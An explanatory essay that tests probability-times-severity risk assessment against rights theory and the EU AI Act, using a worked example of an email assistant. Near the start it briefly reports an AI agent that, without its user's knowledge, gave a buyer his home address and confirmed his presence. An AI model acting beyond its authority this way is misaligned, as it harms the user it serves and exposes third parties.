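# Can probability-times-severity risk management coherently handle rights violations by AI systems?

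## What does a risk assessment ask, and what does a right demand?

Risk management means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely and how bad each possibility is, and what to do about it. Lawmakers and standards bodies now apply it to artificial intelligence, and they want companies to include harms to fundamental rights, such as privacy, in their assessments. This creates a difficulty because a risk calculation adds up gains and losses across everyone affected, while people usually understand a right as a limit on what others may do to its holder for somebody else's benefit, even when the total gains would exceed the holder's loss. Whether the two can be combined is partly a question of arithmetic and partly a question of ethics, and a worked case helps separate them.

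### The assistant and its sum

A hypothetical AI assistant reads its users' email, calendars and contacts and runs errands for them. It has 80 million users, and it also handles information about 20 million people who never signed up but whose addresses and messages are in users' accounts. Each of these 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance each year that the assistant will reveal something private about them, seriously enough to infringe their right to privacy.

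Failures of this kind do happen. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, describes a Toronto man who let Muse, Meta's AI agent, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from the man's account confirming that he was there. People can also be exposed without giving an agent access to their accounts. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research into how people can use chatbots to find others' personal information. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a journalist describes such a disclosure, though both details were out of date. These reports establish that this type of harm occurs but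 not how often, and the one-in-a-million figure is a stipulation.

Suppose also that one disclosure has a severity of 1,000 units and that each user gets 0.01 units of benefit from the assistant per year. The 1,000 is provisional because people dispute whether anyone can measure the severity of a rights infringement at all.

An assessor can now calculate the expected harm, which is the sum, over all the possible harms, of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity:

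expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

The assistant poses only one possible harm to each person, so the expected harm per person is 1/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 0.001 units a year. Multiplying this by the number of people gives the total expected harm.

| | People | Expected disclosures per year | Expected harm (units) | Benefit (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 million | 80 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
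| Non-users | 20 million | 20 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100 million | 100 | 100,000 | 800,000 |

The benefit is eight times the expected harm, so the assistant passes the risk assessment. A disclosure would have to be more than eight times as severe, or more than eight times as likely, to change that result. But the company that launches the assistant should still expect to expose the private information of about 100 people every year, 20 of whom get no benefit from it.

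This procedure is conventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the use of "risk" to mean probability times severity in risk analysis to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. This is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts think it is the only correct one. AI laws and standards define risk similarly, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

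*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also proposes weighing risks to rights against benefits, using the example of software that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. Assessors first determine the magnitude of the risk from its likelihood and severity, then weigh the benefits against the possible detriments. If the benefits are significantly greater, the software may be suitable despite the risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's main AI law, likewise argues that rights protection and quantified risk are compatible. But it notes that multiplying probability by severity gives an extremely grave impact on rights a mild score if the impact is improbable enough, although the law treats some impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability.

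Multiplying probability by severity also ignores how risk is distributed among people. Suppose someone must choose between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the first, which leaves one person very likely to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk uses these figures to show that the rule leaves no room for a common idea of fairness, that no individual should face a very high risk. Similarly, a version of the assistant that was certain to expose the same 100 named people every year, and nobody else, would have exactly the expected harm shown in the table.

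### Claims, constraints and infringements

The rights in question here are claim-rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty can be to refrain from an action. An employee's claim to her wages comes from a contract and holds against one employer, whereas a child's claim against abuse needs no contract and holds against everybody. These duties are special because they are directed, meaning that they are owed to someone. An employer who fails to pay does something wrong and, more specifically, wrongs the employee, who is the one who can complain.

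In the example, each of the 100 million people has a claim against the company that runs the assistant that it not reveal their private information. Whether the software itself could owe anyone anything is a separate question. The company therefore has a separate duty to each person, and it can't discharge its duty to one by keeping its duty to the rest. If the assistant gives 100 people's addresses to strangers, the safety of the other 99,999,900 addresses doesn't answer the complaint of anyone whose address was revealed.

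This definition gives the duty a certain structure but leaves open how strong it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights notes. To describe a duty's strength, philosophers use the idea of a deontic constraint, a duty that forbids an act even when the act would bring about more good overall. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good and that don't come from a special relationship such as parenthood.

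The standard illustration is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Killing the one would leave four more people alive, but almost everybody thinks the surgeon must not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts deontologists, who can explain this reaction by a constraint, with consequentialists, who judge choices by the states of affairs that result and so still need to account for it. Constraints needn't be absolute. Some philosophers think nothing could justify breaking one, while others think only a catastrophe could.

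Constraints also apply to matters less serious than life and death. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that there would be more good in the world if Alfred took a certain aspirin tablet. That alone doesn't justify giving it to him, since the tablet may belong to Bert, who doesn't want Alfred to have it, or to Alfred, who doesn't want to take it.

Thomson also distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right when they bring about what the holder has a right against, and violates it when they also act wrongly, that is, without justification. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only available supply is in a locked box on your back porch while you are away and can't be reached. Thomson thinks that people who break open the box to save the child act permissibly, so they infringe your property rights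 without violating them. She argues that they still infringe a right because they must afterwards at least offer to pay towards the box and the drug, and it's hard to see why they would owe you anything if you had no right against what they did. Killing you to save the child would not be permissible, because the right not to be killed is much more stringent than a right over a box.

Some philosophers, called specificationists, deny that a right can be permissibly infringed. They say every right has its exceptions built in, so you never had a right that people leave your drug alone when a child needs it to live, and taking it infringes nothing. The usual objections are that no one could list all the exceptions to even the simplest right, that rights so defined can only be the conclusion of an argument about what to do and never a premise, and that the view can't easily explain why you are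 still owed an apology and payment. The disagreement matters for risk assessment mostly because of this last point. On Thomson's view, a company may be justified in what it did and still owe something to the people it exposed to risk, which an assessment that ends with "pass" doesn't record.

### Each person and the total

When the assistant reveals a woman's address, then, the company has infringed her right. Whether it has also violated her right depends on whether the infringement was justified. The obvious candidate for a justification is the 800,000 units of benefit. A defender of the assessment can say that these override her claim much as the child's need overrides yours.

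An important difference between the cases is who has more at stake. In the porch case, the person who benefits has a life at stake, while the person who bears the loss has only a box and some medicine at stake. In the assistant case, the woman loses more than any user gains, and only the users' combined gains outweigh her loss. She loses 1,000 units from one disclosure and no user gains more than 0.01 in a year, so it takes a year of benefits to 100,000 users to match her loss.

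Many deontologists distrust justifications of this kind. In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar lists typical deontological commitments, including scepticism about making a few people bear significant burdens for benefits that are individually smaller but collectively greater. One rationale is the "separateness of persons". Every wrong is done to somebody, and no one suffers the sum of the wrongs done to different people, so on this view the sum has no moral significance of its own. The same could be said of the 800,000 units of benefit, since no single person enjoys all of them.

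But if harms to different people can't be added, five deaths are no worse than one, and there is no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics reports that few deontologists accept this. Most want numbers to count sometimes, so they have to say when. The assistant's defender can also fairly point out that 80 million users would lose something real, though small, if the company withdrew it.

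There is a further complication. On the day of the launch the assistant hasn't revealed anything about anyone, and nearly all of the 100 million people will get through the year unharmed. What the company has done to each of them is expose them to a chance. Three terms describe the moral questions that follow:

- *Risk imposition* is an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If every such act infringed a right, hardly anyone could drive a car, an objection known as the paralysis problem.
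- *Consent* is a right-holder's use of their power to waive a claim, as when someone invites a neighbour in and so gives up the claim that the neighbour stay out.
- *Aggregation* is the adding up of different people's claims or harms, so that a large number of small ones can outweigh a serious one.

### Three things "coherent" can mean

People who call probability-times-severity assessment of rights incoherent may be making any of three different complaints, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

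**Measurement.** The figures have to measure how bad or good each outcome is relative to the others. If a disclosure has severity 1,000 and a year's use has a benefit of 0.01, the disclosure is 100,000 times as bad as the year's use is good. If the figures show only that a disclosure is much worse than a year's use is good, 10,000 would do as well as 1,000. But with 10,000, the expected harm is 1,000,000 units, which exceeds the benefit, so the assistant fails. The verdict then depends on an arbitrary choice of figure and isn't a finding about the assistant.

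An assessor's decisions have to be consistent with one another. An assessor who rejects the worldwide launch because 100 disclosures a year are too many, but then approves ten regional launches with ten expected disclosures each, has approved the same total they rejected. Comparing expected harm with expected benefit avoids this inconsistency. Each region has 10,000 units of expected harm against 80,000 of benefit, the same ratio as the worldwide launch, so the assessor would approve both.

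However, it is less clear than it seems how much consistency to require. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Lazar cites a counterexample from the philosopher Frances Kamm about what morality permits. You may go golfing rather than take a great risk to yourself to save a drowning child, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment. If that's right, ordinary morality sometimes violates transitivity.

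**Fidelity** requires the verdicts to match what rights require. Good numbers and consistent choices don't guarantee this. Consistency is a formal demand, and as Lazar puts it, one can be "a consistent moral monster". For example, a company that entered a severity of zero for every non-user could apply the rule without contradiction while treating 20 million people as if they had no rights.

Fidelity is also hard to judge from one verdict, since an assessor can reach the right answer for reasons that have nothing to do with rights. A better test is to change the case and see whether the answers still agree. Suppose the risk to users stays the same, but each non-user's yearly chance of a disclosure rises from one in a million to thirty in a million. The company should then expect to expose 600 non-users a year along with the 80 users. Expected harm rises to 680,000 units, which is still below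 800,000, so anyone who goes by the sum alone has to pass the assistant again, although nearly nine in ten of the people it exposes never used it.

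## How do AI laws and standards apply probability and severity to rights?

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which is a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act contains no instruction to multiply the two. The harms are to health, safety or fundamental rights, which include human dignity, free expression, the protection of personal data and a fair trial.

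The definition comes from product safety. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, by Gustavo Gil Gasiola, Sarah Cen and Frederike Zufall, notes that a 2019 EU regulation on monitoring products for sale contains a similar definition. It also notes that the Commission, which proposed the Act and issues guidance on it, has never presented a specific method for calculating these risks. Readers therefore have to work out how probability and severity apply to rights from the individual provisions.

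### What the Act bans

The Act bans some AI practices, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other systems largely alone.

Most of the original bans in Article 5 don't mention probability. With some exceptions, police may not use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible spaces, and nobody has to estimate how likely such a system is to harm anyone. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Probability does matter in a few of the bans. For example, the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities covers only those that cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to.

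Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider (whoever puts the system on the market) breaks the rule if the system exists for that purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Deployers, who use the system, break the rule only if they set out to make such material.

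### What high-risk systems have to go through

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III to the Act. The listed uses are in areas such as hiring, education, policing, asylum and public benefits.

The assistant fits neither description. Running errands with someone's email isn't on the list, so unless the Commission added that use, the duties for high-risk systems wouldn't apply, whether the assistant exposed 100 people a year or 10,000. EU data protection law would still apply. But if a city council used a version of the assistant to help decide who is eligible for benefits, that use would be on the list.

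A system on the list can still escape high-risk status. Under Article 6(3), on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, it isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To rely on this, the provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
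- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

These conditions concern how much the system influences a decision, and none of them mentions probability. A version of the assistant that only sorted the council's incoming forms might qualify, but one that profiled claimants could not, because every system on the list that profiles people stays high-risk.

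An earlier legislative text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration. The final Act has no such definition. The European Commission had until February 2026 to issue guidelines with practical examples, but its page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still refers to a draft. In the meantime, the provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the system.

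If the system stays high-risk, its provider must run the risk management process set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page as of July 2026. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat these steps throughout the system's life. The remaining, or residual, risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 gives no figure or formula for "acceptable", but it requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

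Article 9 is stricter than the assistant's sum in that providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, even when the benefits outweigh the harm. If a simple filter could stop half the disclosures, the provider would normally have to add it, even if the benefits were already eight times the expected harm. Article 9 is also narrower, because it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, such as a leak of claimants' addresses. It may not cover a claimant's objection to having software screen her application at all, because no redesign would fix that.

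The council would itself have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, it would have to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It would also have to set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain, and send the results to the national regulator. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so most private employers who screen job applicants with AI have no such duty.

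Article 27 refers to "risks of harm", and Article 3 defines risk in terms of probability and severity. But Article 27 doesn't require the council to rate or combine them, or to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also doesn't require the council to show that an interference with a claimant's rights is justified. Deciding which rights to consider is also difficult. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) argues that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

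### What the 2026 amendment changed

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's July amendment sets these dates:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
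| Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 6, 9 and 27 for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 6 and 9 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So if the council's version of the assistant went on sale before December 2027 and its design did not change significantly, its provider would have until August 2030 to meet Article 9's requirements.

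The amendment changed the rights assessment but left the definition of risk, the exemption in Article 6(3) and the text of Article 9 unchanged. Previously, if a deployer had done a data protection impact assessment that met some of the obligations, the rights assessment had to complement it. The deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the earlier assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows rights assessments to data protection. That would matter a good deal for the council, because its system could discriminate against claimants without leaking any of their records.

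### Other laws and standards

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, both refer to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights, but neither defines risk directly. The Digital Services Act might apply to the assistant even though the AI Act's high-risk rules don't. If the assistant were part of a very large online platform, the assessment would start with the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform, according to the preamble to the EU's July amendment.

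The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In practice these are usually the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment, so a disclosure of personal data counts as a risk if the company aims to protect privacy, or at least to avoid fines and bad publicity.

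Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (whether anyone can put it right). A company that can't address every impact at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irremediable, but it can't ignore the rest. The official commentary adds that supporting human rights in other ways doesn't offset a failure to respect them, which leaves little room for weighing 800,000 units of convenience against 100 disclosures. The number of people affected still matters, because scope is part of severity.

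The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 to accompany its treaty on AI. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance. Assessors analyse the system's context, consult the people it may affect, assess the risks and impacts, and draw up a plan to mitigate them. They consider the scale, scope and reversibility of each impact along with its probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall cite HUDERIA among the sources that give probability secondary importance when the harm is an interference with rights.

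### Three readings of "combination"

Since the AI Act doesn't define "combination", Gasiola, Cen and Zufall consider three ways to read it.

The simplest reading is expected risk, the same sum used for the assistant. The assessor classes the system as high-risk if the total exceeds a threshold. This method can rank rare, serious harms below frequent, minor ones. For example, an app might have a 0.9 chance each year of sending a person one annoying message, which has a severity of 1. Its expected harm is 0.9 units per person, compared with 0.001 for the assistant. On this reading, the app is 900 times as risky as the assistant, which sometimes gives people's addresses to strangers.

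Another reading balances four quantities: the expected risk without regulation, the benefit of the system's purpose, the amount by which regulation would reduce the risk, and the cost of regulation to providers, deployers and regulators. The regulator picks the lowest risk class that keeps the balanced risk acceptable. For the assistant, the expected risk is 100,000 units and the benefit is 800,000. If mandatory safeguards would prevent half the disclosures, they would reduce the risk by 50,000 units. They would be worth imposing at a cost of 30,000 units but not at 60,000. In the second case, about 50 people a year would lose their privacy because the safeguards would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth.

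The third reading is severity-first. The regulator assesses severity, then estimates probability only for systems above a severity threshold. With a threshold of 500, the regulator would examine the assistant, whose disclosures have a severity of 1,000, and ignore the annoying app. A regulator who started with probability and had a cut-off of one in a thousand would do the reverse. The order matters when there is only one cut-off and the regulator weighs probability and severity together after that. If both numbers had to exceed fixed cut-offs, the same systems would pass in either order.

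Gasiola, Cen and Zufall think the Act implies a mixture of balancing and a severity-first approach. They cite the exceptions in Article 5 as evidence of balancing. Emotion recognition intrudes on a worker to the same extent whatever its purpose, yet a medical purpose moves it from the banned class to the high-risk one. They hold that harm to the core of a fundamental right always outweighs a system's purpose, but they also allow that a very low probability of such harm might move the system from banned to high-risk, where it is permitted subject to safeguards.

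### Does Article 5 rule out expected risk?

They argue against the pure expected-risk reading mainly by citing the bans, which they interpret as applying no matter how unlikely the harm is. Their main example is the ban on real-time biometric identification by police.

The example is weaker than it looks, because someone who relied entirely on expected risk could also support the ban. A camera system that compares every passing face with a watchlist interferes with the privacy of everyone who walks past it, so the probability of harm is close to one and the expected risk is high.

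Lawmakers can also arrive at a flat rule by considering probabilities. A driver over the alcohol limit breaks the law however unlikely a crash is that night, but lawmakers chose the limit because drunk drivers crash more often. Similarly, the drafters of a ban may have considered probability even if the ban contains no probability test.

Article 5 takes probability into account where a grave harm can be improbable. Its rule on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only if harm is at least reasonably likely. Its new rule on child sexual abuse material concerns one of the gravest harms in the Act, but a provider whose image generator has adequate safeguards doesn't break the rule if the generator very occasionally produces such material.

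The new bans create a different problem for expected risk. Suppose two image generators produce abusive images equally often. One was built to make them, while the other is a general tool with good safeguards. The Act bans the first and allows the second, though the probability and severity are the same. The ban would apply even if the purpose-built tool had hardly any users, so purpose isn't just a predictor of how often a system will cause harm. A severity-first approach can't explain the difference either, since the images are equally severe.

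Article 5 therefore counts against reading the Act as a single threshold on expected harm, but mainly because purpose matters. It supports severity-first less than Gasiola, Cen and Zufall suggest. The high-risk rules support their argument better, because lawmakers first picked out uses with severe potential impacts and then let providers show that a particular system poses no significant risk.

### Objections from opposite directions

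Some legal scholars object to applying a product-safety definition of risk to rights. A kettle manufacturer can test how often its kettles burn people, improve the design, and stop when burns are rare enough. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who study technology regulation, understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If rights are boundaries, it's not obvious that any rate of crossing them is acceptable. Under Article 9, the provider estimates the risk to benefit claimants and decides which safeguards are enough, without having to consult the claimants.

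Gasiola, Cen and Zufall reply that lawmakers can't avoid comparing risks. Unless every AI system faces the same regulation, somebody has to decide which ones need more, and courts already assess how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it was proportionate. This is a good argument for ranking risks to rights, but it doesn't show that a low enough risk is acceptable to the people who bear it, which is what the critics doubt.

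Martin Ebers, a law professor, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the Act isn't risk-based enough, because it lacks a proper analysis of risks against benefits, relies too little on empirical evidence, and sorts systems into predefined categories. The assistant seems to support his point, since it exposes 100 people a year but is subject to none of the duties in Article 9, while a rarely used hiring tool might be subject to all of them. But the list is much harder to manipulate than a number. A company can't get its hiring tool off the list just by producing a lower estimate of expected harm, although the exception in Article 6(3) gives it some room to argue.

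### How companies and public bodies assess risks to rights

All of this assumes that providers and deployers can assess risks to rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined whether they can in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 December 2025, which draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*, the study included 38 interviews with providers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, covering asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The study also used desk research and focus groups, with fieldwork in 2024, according to van der Have's presentation of it, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025).

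FRA (2025) reports that many people working with high-risk AI have little awareness of the different rights it can affect and don't know how to assess or mitigate risks to those rights systematically. FRA also warns that the Act's broad definitions of AI and of high-risk systems could create loopholes. In a summary for the criminal law journal eucrim, Riehle highlights the exemption from high-risk status, which companies could interpret broadly enough to cover law enforcement systems that substantially affect rights. She also reports FRA's conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient, because the people doing them lack knowledge and may do only the minimum needed to comply.

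Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common these problems are. They also took place around the time the EU adopted the Act, when people were still unsure what it required, and some may know more by now. But the Act relies heavily on self-assessment, and better knowledge wouldn't remove a company's incentive to report a low risk.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall call this danger "risk hacking". For example, a company that estimates probability purely from past frequency can collect very little data, observe no harm, and report a probability of zero. Suppose the assistant's maker runs a one-year pilot with 100,000 people and no disclosures occur. Going by past frequency, the expected harm of a full launch is zero. But if the true chance of a disclosure were 30 in a million per person, about one in twenty such pilots would still have no disclosures. At that rate, a launch to 100 million people would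 cause 3,000 disclosures a year, or 3,000,000 units of expected harm, which is nearly four times the benefit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that a regulator would see the 3,000,000 as well as the zero.

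## Can the severity of a rights infringement be measured?

The assistant passes its assessment if a disclosure has a severity of 1,000 units and fails if it has a severity of 10,000, so the result depends on finding the right figure. Even Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, who defend quantified risk in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, accept that severity is difficult to measure. When someone's personal data leaks, the harm may lie in a loss of control or a fear of misuse, neither of which leaves visible evidence. People also value the same thing differently. A shopkeeper who lives above the shop has little reason to hide his home address, but a woman hiding from a former husband keeps hers secret.

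### Yes-or-no rights and degrees of harm

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, describe two legal traditions for such cases. In the rights-based tradition, a right is either respected or violated, and nobody has to prove harm. If the assistant sends a woman's address to a stranger who deletes it unread, she still has a valid complaint. This approach takes rights seriously, but it gives an assessor no way to grade severity, so a leaked address counts the same as a leaked psychiatric record.

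In the harm-based tradition, risk depends on how likely a bad event is and how much damage it would do. This works well for lost money and injuries, which accountants and doctors already know how to measure. Malgieri and Santos object that it tends to overlook everything else. An employer who secretly reads a worker's messages for a year but never acts on them may cause no damage that this method would measure.

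One proposal is to keep the rights-based approach but measure *interferences* with rights, which come in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them in the crowd is worse, filming them through their living room window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is close to the worst interference possible. European courts already reason this way. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding whether a state may limit these rights involves "measuring the seriousness of the interference". *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large platforms under the Digital Services Act, likewise has assessors rate the degree of interference and leaves lawyers to decide whether a right has been violated.

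The two traditions are easier to reconcile than they look. A court can find someone guilty of theft, which is a yes-or-no matter, and then ask how much they stole. Similarly, on Thomson's view, a person either infringes a right or doesn't, but some rights are far more stringent than others.

However, whether an interference is a violation depends on its justification as well as its severity. Police who film a suspect's living room with a warrant may act lawfully, while a neighbour who films someone's garden out of spite may not, though the police intrude more. Malgieri and Santos are therefore not quite right to describe the spectrum as running from ordinary social contact up to violations, as if a violation were just a very severe interference. A severity scale can measure how serious an interference is without showing whether it wrongs anyone.

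### Rating one disclosure

Malgieri and Santos sort their parameters into three groups: objective features of the breach, how people perceive it, and its consequences in people's lives. An assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high. Suppose the assistant is selling a bicycle for a user and mistakenly sends the buyer the address of a friend in the user's contacts who never signed up. An assessor might rate this disclosure as follows.

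| Group | Parameter | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the law treats as serious | High | The GDPR reserves its highest fines for breaches such as those of its basic principles |
| | Reversibility of the breach | High | Nobody can unsend the message |
| | Duration | Low | It is a single message |
| | Scope | High | The same fault puts 100 million people at risk |
| | Other rules broken at once | Medium | Several data protection rules apply, but they protect much the same interest |
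| Perception | Society | Medium | Many people give out their address, but few want software to do it for them |
| | Affected groups | High | People who have fled a violent partner may depend on secrecy |
| | The individual | Unknown | The company can't identify her in advance |
| Consequences | Money | Low | She loses little unless she has to move |
| | Time | Medium | She may spend days changing locks and making complaints |
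| | Scale | Low | One disclosure affects one household |
| | Reversibility of the effects | High | The buyer will still know where she lives |
| | Well-being | Medium | She may feel afraid at home even if the buyer never comes |

Five of these ratings are high, four are medium and three are low. Malgieri and Santos call the parameters "additive", but they give no weights and no rule for adding them up. They say that determining severity is "not a straightforward mathematical calculation" and that someone has to judge the case as a whole. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether the severity of this disclosure is medium or high.

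Counting the "highs" wouldn't help, because the parameters overlap. Reversibility appears twice, and Malgieri and Santos admit that the line between a breach and its effects isn't always clear. The number of people affects both scope and scale. The calculation for the assistant multiplies the severity of one disclosure by the expected number of disclosures, so if an assessor has already rated the severity higher because many people are at risk, those people are counted twice.

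Perceptions are the hardest part to use before a launch. The company can consult a sample of people who might be affected, but it can't ask the 100 whose information it will reveal. Those people may also misjudge what happened to them or never find out. Someone whose address went to a burglar without her knowledge would report no distress.

Even so, the list is useful because it replaces words like "gravity" and "magnitude", which are little more than synonyms for severity, with features an assessor can check. It also leaves out the company's intentions. The woman's position is the same whether the company was careless or malicious, and Malgieri and Santos think intentions should affect the punishment but not the severity.

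### Why the numbers on a risk matrix can mislead

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distances between them. A cardinal scale, such as temperature, also measures those distances. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, uses this contrast to explain why rights infringements are difficult to measure. A sensor can give a room's temperature as an exact number, but no instrument can do the same for the discrimination a credit scoring system causes.

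Expected harm requires a severity scale with a true zero, because the formula treats a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 1,000 as equal to a harm of 100 that is certain to occur. Length has a true zero, so 20 metres is twice 10 metres. Temperature in Celsius doesn't meet this requirement, since zero is only the freezing point of water and 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

Many risk assessors ignore this problem, number the levels of an ordinal scale and multiply the numbers. Suppose an assessor scores the likelihood and severity of two of the assistant's failures from 1 to 5. A colleague then rescores the five severity levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order.

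| Failure | Likelihood | Severity (1 to 5) | Product | Severity (1 to 16) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a home address to a stranger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Shows a colleague a private appointment | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The appointment is the bigger risk on the original scores, but after rescoring, the address is the bigger risk by a factor of two. Neither assessor has made a mistake, since they agree about which failure is more severe and how likely each one is. They differ only in how far apart they put the levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall note that some proposals for rating interferences with rights space their levels geometrically, as the doubling scale does.

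*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) lists several formulas for combining likelihood and severity, including their average, and notes that the choice of formula influences which risks get priority. With the scores from 1 to 5, the two failures have the same average, 3.5, although their products differ.

Ordinal scores are enough for some comparisons. If one failure is both more likely and more severe than another, it ranks as the greater risk however the levels are numbered. Some measures also need only a ranking. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks groups of people by the severity of the harms to them, then calculates how concentrated recorded AI incidents are across those groups. But the assistant's assessment depends on whether the harm of 100 disclosures outweighs the benefit of 800,000 units of convenience, and an assessor can't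 determine that from a ranking.

### Mantelero's matrix

Mantelero's own model avoids the problem by using no numbers. Severity depends on the gravity of the harm to the right and on the effort needed to overcome and reverse it. Likelihood depends on the probability of harm and on exposure, meaning how many of the people potentially at risk could be affected. An assessor rates each of these on four levels, from low to very high, so there is no middle level to default to.

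A matrix then turns each pair of ratings into a single level. For the misdirected address, the assessor might rate gravity as high and effort as very high, since the only complete remedy is for the woman to move. One matrix combines these two ratings into a severity level, and another combines severity with likelihood to give the risk. The method involves no multiplication, so rescoring can't reverse the result.

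But someone has to assign a risk level to each cell of the matrix, such as whether very high severity and low likelihood make a medium or a high risk. Mantelero leaves this to experts, who should design a matrix for each case and record their choices. Judging gravity also takes expertise, but there experts can use court decisions on the right in question. By filling in the cells, the experts decide how much a rare but grave harm should count, which would otherwise be determined by multiplying probability by severity.

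Mantelero also refuses to combine the results for different rights into one index. Protecting personal data well doesn't make a discriminatory credit scoring system acceptable. An assessor considers competing interests only after assessing each right separately.

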